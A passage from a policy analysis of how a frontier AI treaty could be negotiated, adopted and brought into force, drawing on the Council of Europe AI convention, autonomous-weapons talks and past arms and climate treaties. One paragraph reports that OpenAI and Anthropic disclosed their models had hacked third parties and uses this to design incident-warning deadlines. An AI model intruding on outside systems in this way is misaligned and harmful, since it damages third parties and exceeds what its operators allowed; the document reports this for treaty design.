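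Accounts differ on why the meetings were closed. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reports that the United States had requested it. Officials told Hoxtell that they wanted to save time and speak candidly, because positions had been leaking. These accounts may both be true. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes blame the example set by the Council's Cybercrime Convention, which they contrast with the open talks that updated its privacy convention. The comparison only partly supports their case, because the Cybercrime Convention now has about 80 parties, including the United States.

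Schneider's arrangement worked less well than he had promised. Hoxtell found that the drafting group's papers were classified, so campaigners couldn't show them to their members, and that observers had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Observers often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. They still won some changes, notably a duty to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights and democracy. The committee also published versions of the text in February and July 2023, which let the public follow it at intervals. In December it decided to release the results of the second reading before the third and last reading, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

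The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a state opted in. American officials could not promise more because Congress had passed no law that would let them. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* explains that the United States had no vote but had leverage, since the treaty would matter much less without American participation.

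The American position largely prevailed. States must still address the risks from private companies, but each can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show that Norway will apply the obligations in full, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

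Open drafting probably would not have produced a stronger rule. The United States had said from the beginning what it could not accept, and public scrutiny would not have changed American law. Closed drafting did make it harder to see who was responsible for the result. In 2023, Euractiv described Washington as the government watering down the treaty. According to Hoxtell's interviews, published eighteen months after the treaty's adoption, American officials wanted it to cover national security uses of AI, and the European Commission had no mandate to agree. European voters who cared about surveillance therefore had little chance to pressure the right government at the time.

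The committee finished the text in March 2024, about six months later than it had planned in January 2023. Foreign ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature on 5 September. By autumn 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the EU. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

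The closed drafting probably isn't the main reason for the delay. Portfolio's Hungarian analysis *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", 2026) points to slow domestic procedures and suggests that governments may be wary of the conference of parties, which would start interpreting the treaty once it was in force. Admitting the United States to the closed drafting helped secure its signature, but the Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order behind the Biden administration's position, and American ratification now looks unlikely.

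### What to do about AI developers

The drafting group in Strasbourg excluded both companies and campaigners, but a frontier AI negotiation should treat the two separately. Developers hold most of the technical facts but also have money at stake, and some could gain if the treaty restricts their competitors.

Negotiators could give AI developers seats. The International Labour Organization does something like this. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. Employers and workers have opposing interests, so each group can challenge the other's claims. But frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, almost all in two countries, and no organised group with comparable expertise to oppose them. Developers with seats would also vote on limits to their own products.

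Hearings are less risky. Developers would answer questions in front of all delegations, so small states would hear the same evidence as large ones. Chemical companies took part in the Canberra conference of 1989 in much the same way. But a company can choose what to emphasise, and delegates without technical staff may not know which follow-up questions to ask. Attendance would also depend on how threatened companies felt by the treaty. Hoxtell reports that company attendance at the Strasbourg plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time companies expected the treaty to create few new duties for them.

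Sworn technical evidence would be better for facts that decide whether a clause will work. Named engineers would answer written questions and face a penalty for lying. An international conference can't impose that penalty, so each government would take evidence from its own companies under its own law. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to federal officials about a material fact is already a crime. Chinese experts could submit questions through the American delegation, and American experts through the Chinese one.

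OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing that their models had hacked third parties, but they also decided how much to reveal. Delegates drafting the clause on incident warnings could use sworn answers to establish when staff first noticed each intrusion, how long they took to stop it, and who outside the company they told. If the companies needed four days to recognise an incident, a duty to warn other states within 24 hours of its start would be impossible to meet, so the 24 hours would have to run from when the company discovered it.

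Oaths don't help with forecasts, since an engineer can honestly be wrong about what next year's models will do. They also can't make up for missing knowledge. Developers largely design the tests of their own models, so negotiators would still need independent testers to judge whether an answer was adequate.

Excluding companies altogether may not prevent them from capturing the talks. It made little difference in Strasbourg, where companies said little because most governments already shared their preference for flexible, high-level principles. Companies shut out of a conference can also lobby each delegation in its capital, where other delegations can't hear them. It is safer to take their evidence openly where possible, keep them out of the bargaining rooms, and publish a record of every meeting negotiators hold with them.

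The record should continue after the treaty is adopted. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft, which had attended the convention negotiations, to promote human rights in the age of AI. Such an agreement could give governments useful expertise for carrying out a treaty, but it could also give one company influence over what the treaty's duties mean in practice.

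Campaigners have less inside knowledge than developers but are more likely to notice what governments have left out. They could attend the plenary and contact groups, but not the chair's small group, where delegates make their real offers. Giving them two weeks to comment on each full draft would correct the worst fault of the Strasbourg arrangement. Even at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is not a negotiation, participants wanted to know more about how organisers chose the agenda and used submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

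### What to publish, and when

Any paper that goes to 190 delegations will probably leak, as the Danish draft did in Copenhagen, so it is better to publish full drafts on a known schedule and keep secret only offers and technical details that few people hold. Publishing a draft does invite lobbying against every clause, and governments may object to it for that reason. But well-connected lobbyists would obtain the draft anyway, and publication lets their opponents read it too.

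The rule on private US-China talks would probably be the most contentious. Both governments would resist telling allies that they were discussing a treaty, since allies might try to stop them. The rule in the table lets them hold exploratory talks for up to three months before telling the core group. A rule like this might have spared Washington the quarrel with France in 2013. Nobody could enforce it, so it would depend on both governments seeing that surprising an ally can delay them more than informing it would.

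| Document or meeting | Who sees it | When the public sees it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, rules and attendance lists | Everyone | At once | People can check who took part and on what terms |
| Private US-China talks | The two governments, which tell the core group the subject within three months | A summary when the first joint draft appears, and the records after ten years | Both sides can withdraw offers, and allies learn of the talks before the text is fixed |
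| Formal proposals by states | All delegations, at once | Within a week, with the state's name | Voters can see what their government asked for |
| Chair's private consultations | The chair and one delegation | Not during the talks; records after ten years | Delegations will reveal their limits only if rivals don't learn them |
| Chair's small group | Its members, with two reports a day to the plenary | The membership list at once, but not who made which offer | Delegates can compromise without posturing |
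| Full drafts | All delegations and accredited observers, at once | After each reading, with two weeks for comments | Errors and missing subjects come to light while governments can still fix them |
| Plenary meetings | All delegations and observers | Live | States take final positions in public |
| Briefings for legislators | A small cross-party group from each interested legislature | The dates at once, and the content after signature | The treaty doesn't surprise the people who must approve it |
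| Company hearings | All delegations and observers | Live, except for trade secrets | Every state hears the same claims |
| Sworn technical evidence | Government experts with clearance | A summary within a month | Experts can check the facts without exposing model designs or security weaknesses |
| Results of trial inspections | All states see methods and scores; the hosts keep site details | When states receive the scores | Others can judge whether verification works |
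| Meetings between negotiators and companies | Everyone | A monthly list | The public can look for signs of capture |
| Final text | Everyone | At least 30 days before adoption, with any later changes marked | Governments can consult their legislatures before they commit themselves |

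## Adopting the treaty and bringing it into force

A state that loses the vote on adopting a treaty can still refuse to ratify it, so negotiators have to design the decision rule and the entry-into-force clause together.

### Consensus, a vote in reserve, or two thirds

States that expect to be in a minority take part more readily under pure consensus, because they can always block the result.

States can also seek consensus first and vote only if that fails, as the Law of the Sea conference did. A government with few allies then has a reason to settle for a partial concession, because the others can adopt the treaty without it. The quickest rule is the Vienna Convention's default, a two-thirds vote with no duty to seek consensus first, but it gives the majority little reason to listen to states whose ratification it may need later.

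Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that many military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in a consensus forum because they can easily block outcomes they dislike there. It also suggests that promising consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new UN process. That may be true, but the same promise would let either country block any outcome.

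When every state has a veto, adoption becomes less likely as the conference grows. If each state accepts independently with probability 0.99, slightly higher than the 98% in the earlier example, the chance that all *n* states accept is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 92% for 8 states, 28% for 128 and 14% for 193. Under a two-thirds rule, the 193 states would almost certainly adopt the text, and the chance would still be above 99% if each state had only a 75% chance of accepting it.

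Real states often follow their allies, so the odds are better than that. If the 193 states behaved like 20 blocs, each with a 0.99 chance of accepting, all would accept about 82% of the time. Objecting alone is also uncomfortable, so a government that dislikes a text may stay silent unless another speaks first. Bolivia objected alone in Cancún, and the conference president overruled it.

States also differ in how likely they are to accept. Suppose 190 states each have a 99.9% chance of accepting and three great powers each have a 60% chance. The chance that all 193 accept is 18% if the three powers decide independently, but about 50% if they always make the same decision. Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the three powers, so a chair who divided time equally among all delegations would waste most of it.

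The biggest weakness of these calculations is that they treat the text as fixed. Negotiators usually rewrite a text until the most reluctant state can accept it, so a veto often produces a weak agreement instead of an open failure. This happened at a conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026.

### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that these weapons can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike.

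Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that a few military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on binding rules. In 2023 the parties instead asked an expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument and left its legal nature open. The group's Dutch chair developed a rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

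Governments still arrived with very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in early October the United States had proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument.

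On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and is open to all 193 members, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. An analyst quoted in Excélsior calls China's position deliberately ambiguous, because China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured.

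The committee had passed earlier resolutions on the subject by similar majorities. The vote was 164 to 5 in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and 161 to 3 on the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution passed by 156 to 5, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports. The full Assembly's vote that December was 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), so small changes in these totals may only reflect which states were present. The 2026 resolution kept that support even though it asked for more than the earlier ones. The opposition changed more, because the United States had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it.

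The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Two years earlier, a Russian demand for limits on observers had forced the parties to hold their annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

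Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. A two-thirds majority would have needed 86 of 128 votes, so the supporters would probably have won if the conference had been able to hold a vote. Instead, they had to keep weakening the proposal, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

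| Time | State of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around the key terms, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
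| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. But the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Løvold adds that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

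The parties agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Anews, the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Thöni called it a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. Any party can still block the experts' text, and later its adoption as a protocol.

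According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. That same week, American diplomats were resisting binding rules. These positions are compatible if the US government prefers an understanding between leaders to a treaty. That preference would make it very hard to start a frontier AI treaty with 193 states, and somewhat less hard with two.

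### Three ways round a veto

States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, but adopted it in the UN General Assembly. India objected that the text contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament and that the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it, which it saw as an attempt to force it to join. In August 1996 India stopped the conference from adopting the text or sending it to the Assembly. Australia then submitted the same text directly to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

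Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, planned for a veto. In 2009 the United States agreed to support negotiations only if they worked by consensus. A conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States and others asked for more time. When the General Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, it kept the subject on its agenda so that supporters could bring the text back to the Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on 28 March. Five days later the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

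Canada took negotiations on banning anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament bodies. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria prepared the draft, and states that wanted a ban led the talks. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay for some duties, but the other states refused. The negotiating states could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote but did not need to, and 122 states signed the treaty that December.

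| | Test ban | Arms Trade Treaty | Landmine ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | India's veto | Vetoes by Iran, North Korea and Syria | No agreement on a ban in the consensus forum |
| Way round it | A vote in the General Assembly | A vote in the General Assembly, planned in advance | A separate negotiation for willing states |
| Time to adoption | Three weeks after the veto | Five days after the veto | 16 months after the 1996 conference |
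| Ratifications needed | 44 named states | Any 50 states | Any 40 states |
| In force | No | December 2014 | March 1999 |

The General Assembly could adopt the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty quickly because each was already a complete text. Campaigners want to use the same route for autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior, but governments have no finished treaty to vote on. The test ban also had the support of all five recognised nuclear powers, whereas the United States and Russia oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons.

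A vote for a treaty doesn't commit a state to joining it. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and signed it, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 the Trump administration said the country would not become a party. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020.

### What a vote is worth if the leading AI states stay out

Suppose a UN conference adopted limits on frontier training with 163 votes in favour, the United States against and China abstaining. If neither country joined the treaty, its members would host at most about 10% of known computing power.

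A treaty can influence states that stay outside it, which is the best argument for going ahead without them. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, but its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. Absent states could also change their minds. *Just Security* makes this point about the United States, which could later join a possible UN process on military AI.

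A model trained abroad can still harm a country that gives up large training runs. That country therefore gets much less protection than one that clears its mines, which makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do. Countries outside the landmine treaty also became a problem for it once members felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty.

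Large majorities have had little visible effect on the leading AI states so far. The First Committee approved a 2025 resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5 despite American and Russian opposition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States stayed away from the resulting talks the following June. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). A year or two is a short time to judge by, and the landmine treaty took longer than that to change other states' behaviour.

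Without the United States and China, the members of an AI treaty could still usefully share incident warnings and require tests for models sold in their markets. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea belonged, they could also attach conditions to exports of chips and chip-making machines, although the United States and China would probably retaliate. None of this would reliably stop a dangerous training run in either country. Adopting the treaty early could even make a later bargain with them harder, since they might refuse to join a text that others had written, and its members might resist rewriting it.

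A vote on incident warnings may therefore be worthwhile even without the two largest powers, but it is better to require both to agree to training limits, as the sample mandate does.

### When a treaty takes effect

Adopting a treaty by vote removes each state's veto, but an entry-into-force clause can restore it, as the test ban treaty's did. Article XIV of that treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear-armed states wanted a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. If each of the 44 had an independent 99% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only 64%, and the real chances for some were much lower.

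The test ban is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and no other country has openly carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. A similar delay would weaken an AI treaty even more, because its limits depend on access to data centres.

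The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, used a double threshold. At least 55 states had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 64%, but only 47% without Russia. Russia could therefore bargain over its ratification. It ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the following February.

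The Paris Agreement also required 55 states accounting for 55% of emissions to join, but it counted global emissions. China produced about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the other countries could have reached the threshold without them. The two joined together in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later, less than eleven months after its adoption.

### Weighting ratifications by compute

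A frontier AI treaty could count computing power in the same way, but computing power is far more concentrated than emissions. The United States reportedly had 75% of it in 2025, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Any threshold above 25% would therefore require American ratification, because all other countries together hold only 25%. China's ratification would be required only if the threshold were above 85%.

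| Threshold | Smallest way to meet it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | The United States alone | The United States |
| 80% | The United States with either China or half of the remaining compute | The United States |
| 87% | The United States and China | Either of them |
| 92% | The United States, China and others with 2% of the total | Either of them, or nearly all the others together |

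Copying the 55% figure from the climate treaties would therefore be a serious mistake. A minimum number of ratifying states would prevent the treaty from binding the United States alone, but China could still stay out while the limits applied to its main rival. American senators would probably reject the treaty for that reason.

A threshold between 85% and 90% would require both powers without giving anyone else a veto. But that range is narrow, and the shares come from public records that cover a small part of the world's AI supercomputers. If China's true share were 12%, the United States and the rest of the world could reach 88% and satisfy an 87% threshold without China. The shares could also change before enough states had ratified. Fixing them in an annex, as Kyoto did with 1990 emissions, would prevent a dispute over new data centres, but the annex might be badly out of date within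 two years. Negotiators would also have to decide whether chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents count as Malaysian or Chinese.

It would be simpler to name the two states, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its three sponsors to ratify. A clause for AI might say:

> This treaty shall enter into force 30 days after the United States, China and 30 other states have ratified it. At least three of those 30 shall be states listed in Annex A as suppliers of advanced chips or chip-making machines. If the treaty is not in force two years after it opens for signature, the states that have ratified it may apply its rules on incident warnings among themselves.

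Naming two states is much less risky than naming 44, but it gives each of them the leverage Russia had over Kyoto. For example, China could delay its ratification until Washington relaxed export controls. The two-year rule would weaken this tactic only slightly, since it covers only incident warnings. Applying the training limits early would be a mistake, because China would not ratify if doing so could bind it before the United States was bound.

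Withdrawal would cause a similar problem. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. If the United States left, China would still be bound until it also withdrew. The treaty could therefore suspend the training limits if either country gave notice of withdrawal, while keeping the rules on warnings and inspections.

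Developers would also have a reason to rush large training runs before the limits applied. The Vienna Convention requires states that have signed a treaty to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose while they decide whether to ratify, but a government could argue that one more training run wouldn't defeat it. The signatories could agree to apply some duties provisionally, as GATT's members did from 1948 until the mid-1990s. A duty to give notice of large training runs would be a good choice, since it would show whether anyone was rushing.

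### Approval in Washington and Beijing

Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban in 1996, but in October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 against. Opponents doubted that other countries' compliance could be verified and that American weapons would remain reliable without tests. Partisan hostility to Clinton also played a part, and Senate leaders allowed only about two weeks between scheduling the debate and holding the vote.

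The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions. It accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar clause for data centres would give China a reason to claim the same right, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the sites the other most wanted to see. Before the conference adopts the text, negotiators should therefore ask senators what conditions they would attach.

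The president could try to avoid the two-thirds requirement with an executive agreement. If Congress approves the agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, it can pass any necessary domestic law at the same time. Nixon used this route for the 1972 limits on offensive missiles. A president can also make some agreements alone, as Obama did when he joined the Paris Agreement in 2016. Trump withdrew from it, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Senate approval does not reliably prevent such reversals, since presidents have also left treaties that the Senate had approved, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

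The choice would partly depend on what the AI treaty required. The president could probably agree to exchange incident warnings without Congress. Forcing companies to stop a training run or admit foreign inspectors would almost certainly require new legislation. A 1961 US statute also requires either a treaty or legislation for agreements that limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would disagree about whether this applies to limits on a general-purpose model that the armed forces also use.

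In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to refuse one that the leadership supports. But the leadership can also leave a treaty unratified for years. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it, and many observers think it is waiting for the United States to ratify it. The two governments could avoid such a delay by submitting their ratifications on the same day, as Obama and Xi did for the Paris Agreement.

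### States that join later

A state that did not sign in time can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as signature and ratification. The simplest arrangement is for the state to accept the existing text without exceptions. The World Trade Organization instead negotiates terms separately with each applicant. China's negotiations, which began under GATT and continued under the WTO, took 15 years. An AI treaty would need to admit a country that was building large data centres sooner than that.

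Members can press other states to join by restricting trade with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect, which gave states with chemical industries a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips. They should allow at least two years before the restrictions begin, because some governments that support the treaty would need time to get it through slow legislatures.

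A state might also delay joining so that it could finish a large training run and bring in the resulting model. To discourage this, the treaty could require every new member to declare its large clusters and submit for testing any model trained above the threshold since the treaty's adoption. Members would also need a right to restrict the use of a model that failed. Such restrictions would work poorly if the developer had already published the model's weights.

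New members without large data centres present much less risk. They could have more time to set up inspection bodies, and could receive technical help as soon as they joined. If a large data centre were later built in one of them, the full rules should apply before the centre began operating. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to build in whichever new member had the longest grace period.

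## Fitting the steps into one timetable

AI systems keep improving while governments negotiate. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the United Nations panel reports, agents that can complete one-hour tasks at the start of a 24-month negotiation will be able to complete tasks of 11 to 64 hours by the end.

The range is wide partly because the pace has changed. The panel's report charts measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. Task length doubled every 6.6 months over the longer period but has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. At the recent rate, it would grow about 37-fold in two years. These measurements cover only software and research tasks, the trend could slow, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slowest rate, negotiators would finish with a treaty about systems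 quite different from those they studied at the beginning.

### How long past negotiations took

The durations below run from the mandate or the first serious talks, and some would change with a different starting point. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, took ten days if you count only the Moscow talks.

| Negotiation | Counted from | Time to an agreed text | Further time to entry into force |
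|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 11 weeks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Rival drafts of 1965 | About 3 years | 21 months |
| Law of the Sea convention | December 1973 | 8 years 4 months | 12½ years |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | January 1982 | 3 years 2 months | 3½ years |
| START | 1982 | 9 years, with breaks | More than 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft of 1984 | About 8 years | 4 years 7 months |
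| Montreal Protocol on ozone | December 1986 | 9½ months | 15½ months |
| Comprehensive test ban | January 1994 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years |
| Biological weapons protocol | January 1995 | None; talks collapsed after 6½ years | Never |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months |
| Cartagena Protocol | July 1996 | 3½ years | 3 years 7 months |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | 11 months | 17 months |
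| Anti-counterfeiting agreement | June 2008 | Almost 2½ years | Never |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | 3 years 4 months | Almost 21 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | 4 years | Less than 11 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | 3 years 5 months | Not yet open for signature |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | None after 4 years 9 months | Not applicable |
| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | 23 months | Not in force after 2½ years |

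Sixteen of the 18 negotiations produced a text, in a median time of about three years and three months. Only three took less than 24 months, and each had an advantage that a treaty on frontier AI would probably lack. The Montreal Protocol built on an existing convention, the landmine ban went ahead without the largest military powers, and the Council of Europe let each government choose how to deal with private companies. None of the 18 led to a treaty that was in force within 24 months of the start, although the Montreal Protocol took only 25.

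### One treaty or several

The usual way to save time is a framework convention. States first agree on aims, institutions and a procedure for making further rules, and negotiate the detailed duties later. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes a two-step process in which protocols specify obligations that the convention leaves vague. A protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocol. An annex is part of its treaty, and the parties can often change it without a new round of ratifications.

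States can instead write one complete treaty, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules on inspection are much longer than its main articles. Governments then know what they are accepting, and none can take the parts it likes and lose interest in the rest. The drawback is that states can't adopt the easy articles until they agree on the hardest one.

The best argument for working in steps is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its parties to cooperate on research and share information, but it didn't require them to cut production of any chemical. At the same meeting, governments asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare a protocol and, if possible, hold a conference in 1987 to adopt it. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

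The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Parties also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

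The protocol's drafters expected the first limits to be wrong. They let the parties use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, which binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. The parties must try for consensus first but can vote if that fails. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. Every UN member has joined both ozone treaties, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

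CFCs were unusually easy to limit, though. A small number of companies made them, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have nothing equally profitable to sell in place of more capable models. The framework design alone also doesn't explain the success on CFCs, since the 1992 climate convention had much the same structure and its Kyoto Protocol was far less successful.

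### What went wrong with the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement shows how postponing one subject can stop a whole treaty. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* counts 13 formal rounds of negotiation between December 2021 and 16 April 2025, when negotiators finalised the text. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved it the next month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, which had announced its withdrawal from the WHO, did not take part.

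Governments had left the most difficult bargain for an annex. Under it, countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

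The annex was due in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time and would ask to continue until May 2027, unless a special session of the Assembly could finish the work sooner. All member states supported the extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

In September, sixteen months after adopting the agreement, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush because each part of the discussion was foundational. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but the delegations had a point, because countries that give up samples under a vague definition may have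 trouble claiming vaccines later.

The latest round ended on 13 November 2026. The co-chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefits, and three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the aim is still to bring the annex to the Assembly in May 2027. Even if governments meet that date, the treaty will open for signature almost five and a half years after the talks began.

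Developing countries needed signature to wait for the annex. If governments could have joined the agreement without it, developing countries would have accepted duties to prepare for pandemics with no assurance of receiving vaccines. The mistake was announcing the treaty as complete before settling what each side would give the other.

For frontier AI, negotiators could safely leave exact thresholds and sensor designs until later. Postponing a decision on what states without an AI industry receive for accepting limits would be much riskier.

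### The proposals for an AI framework

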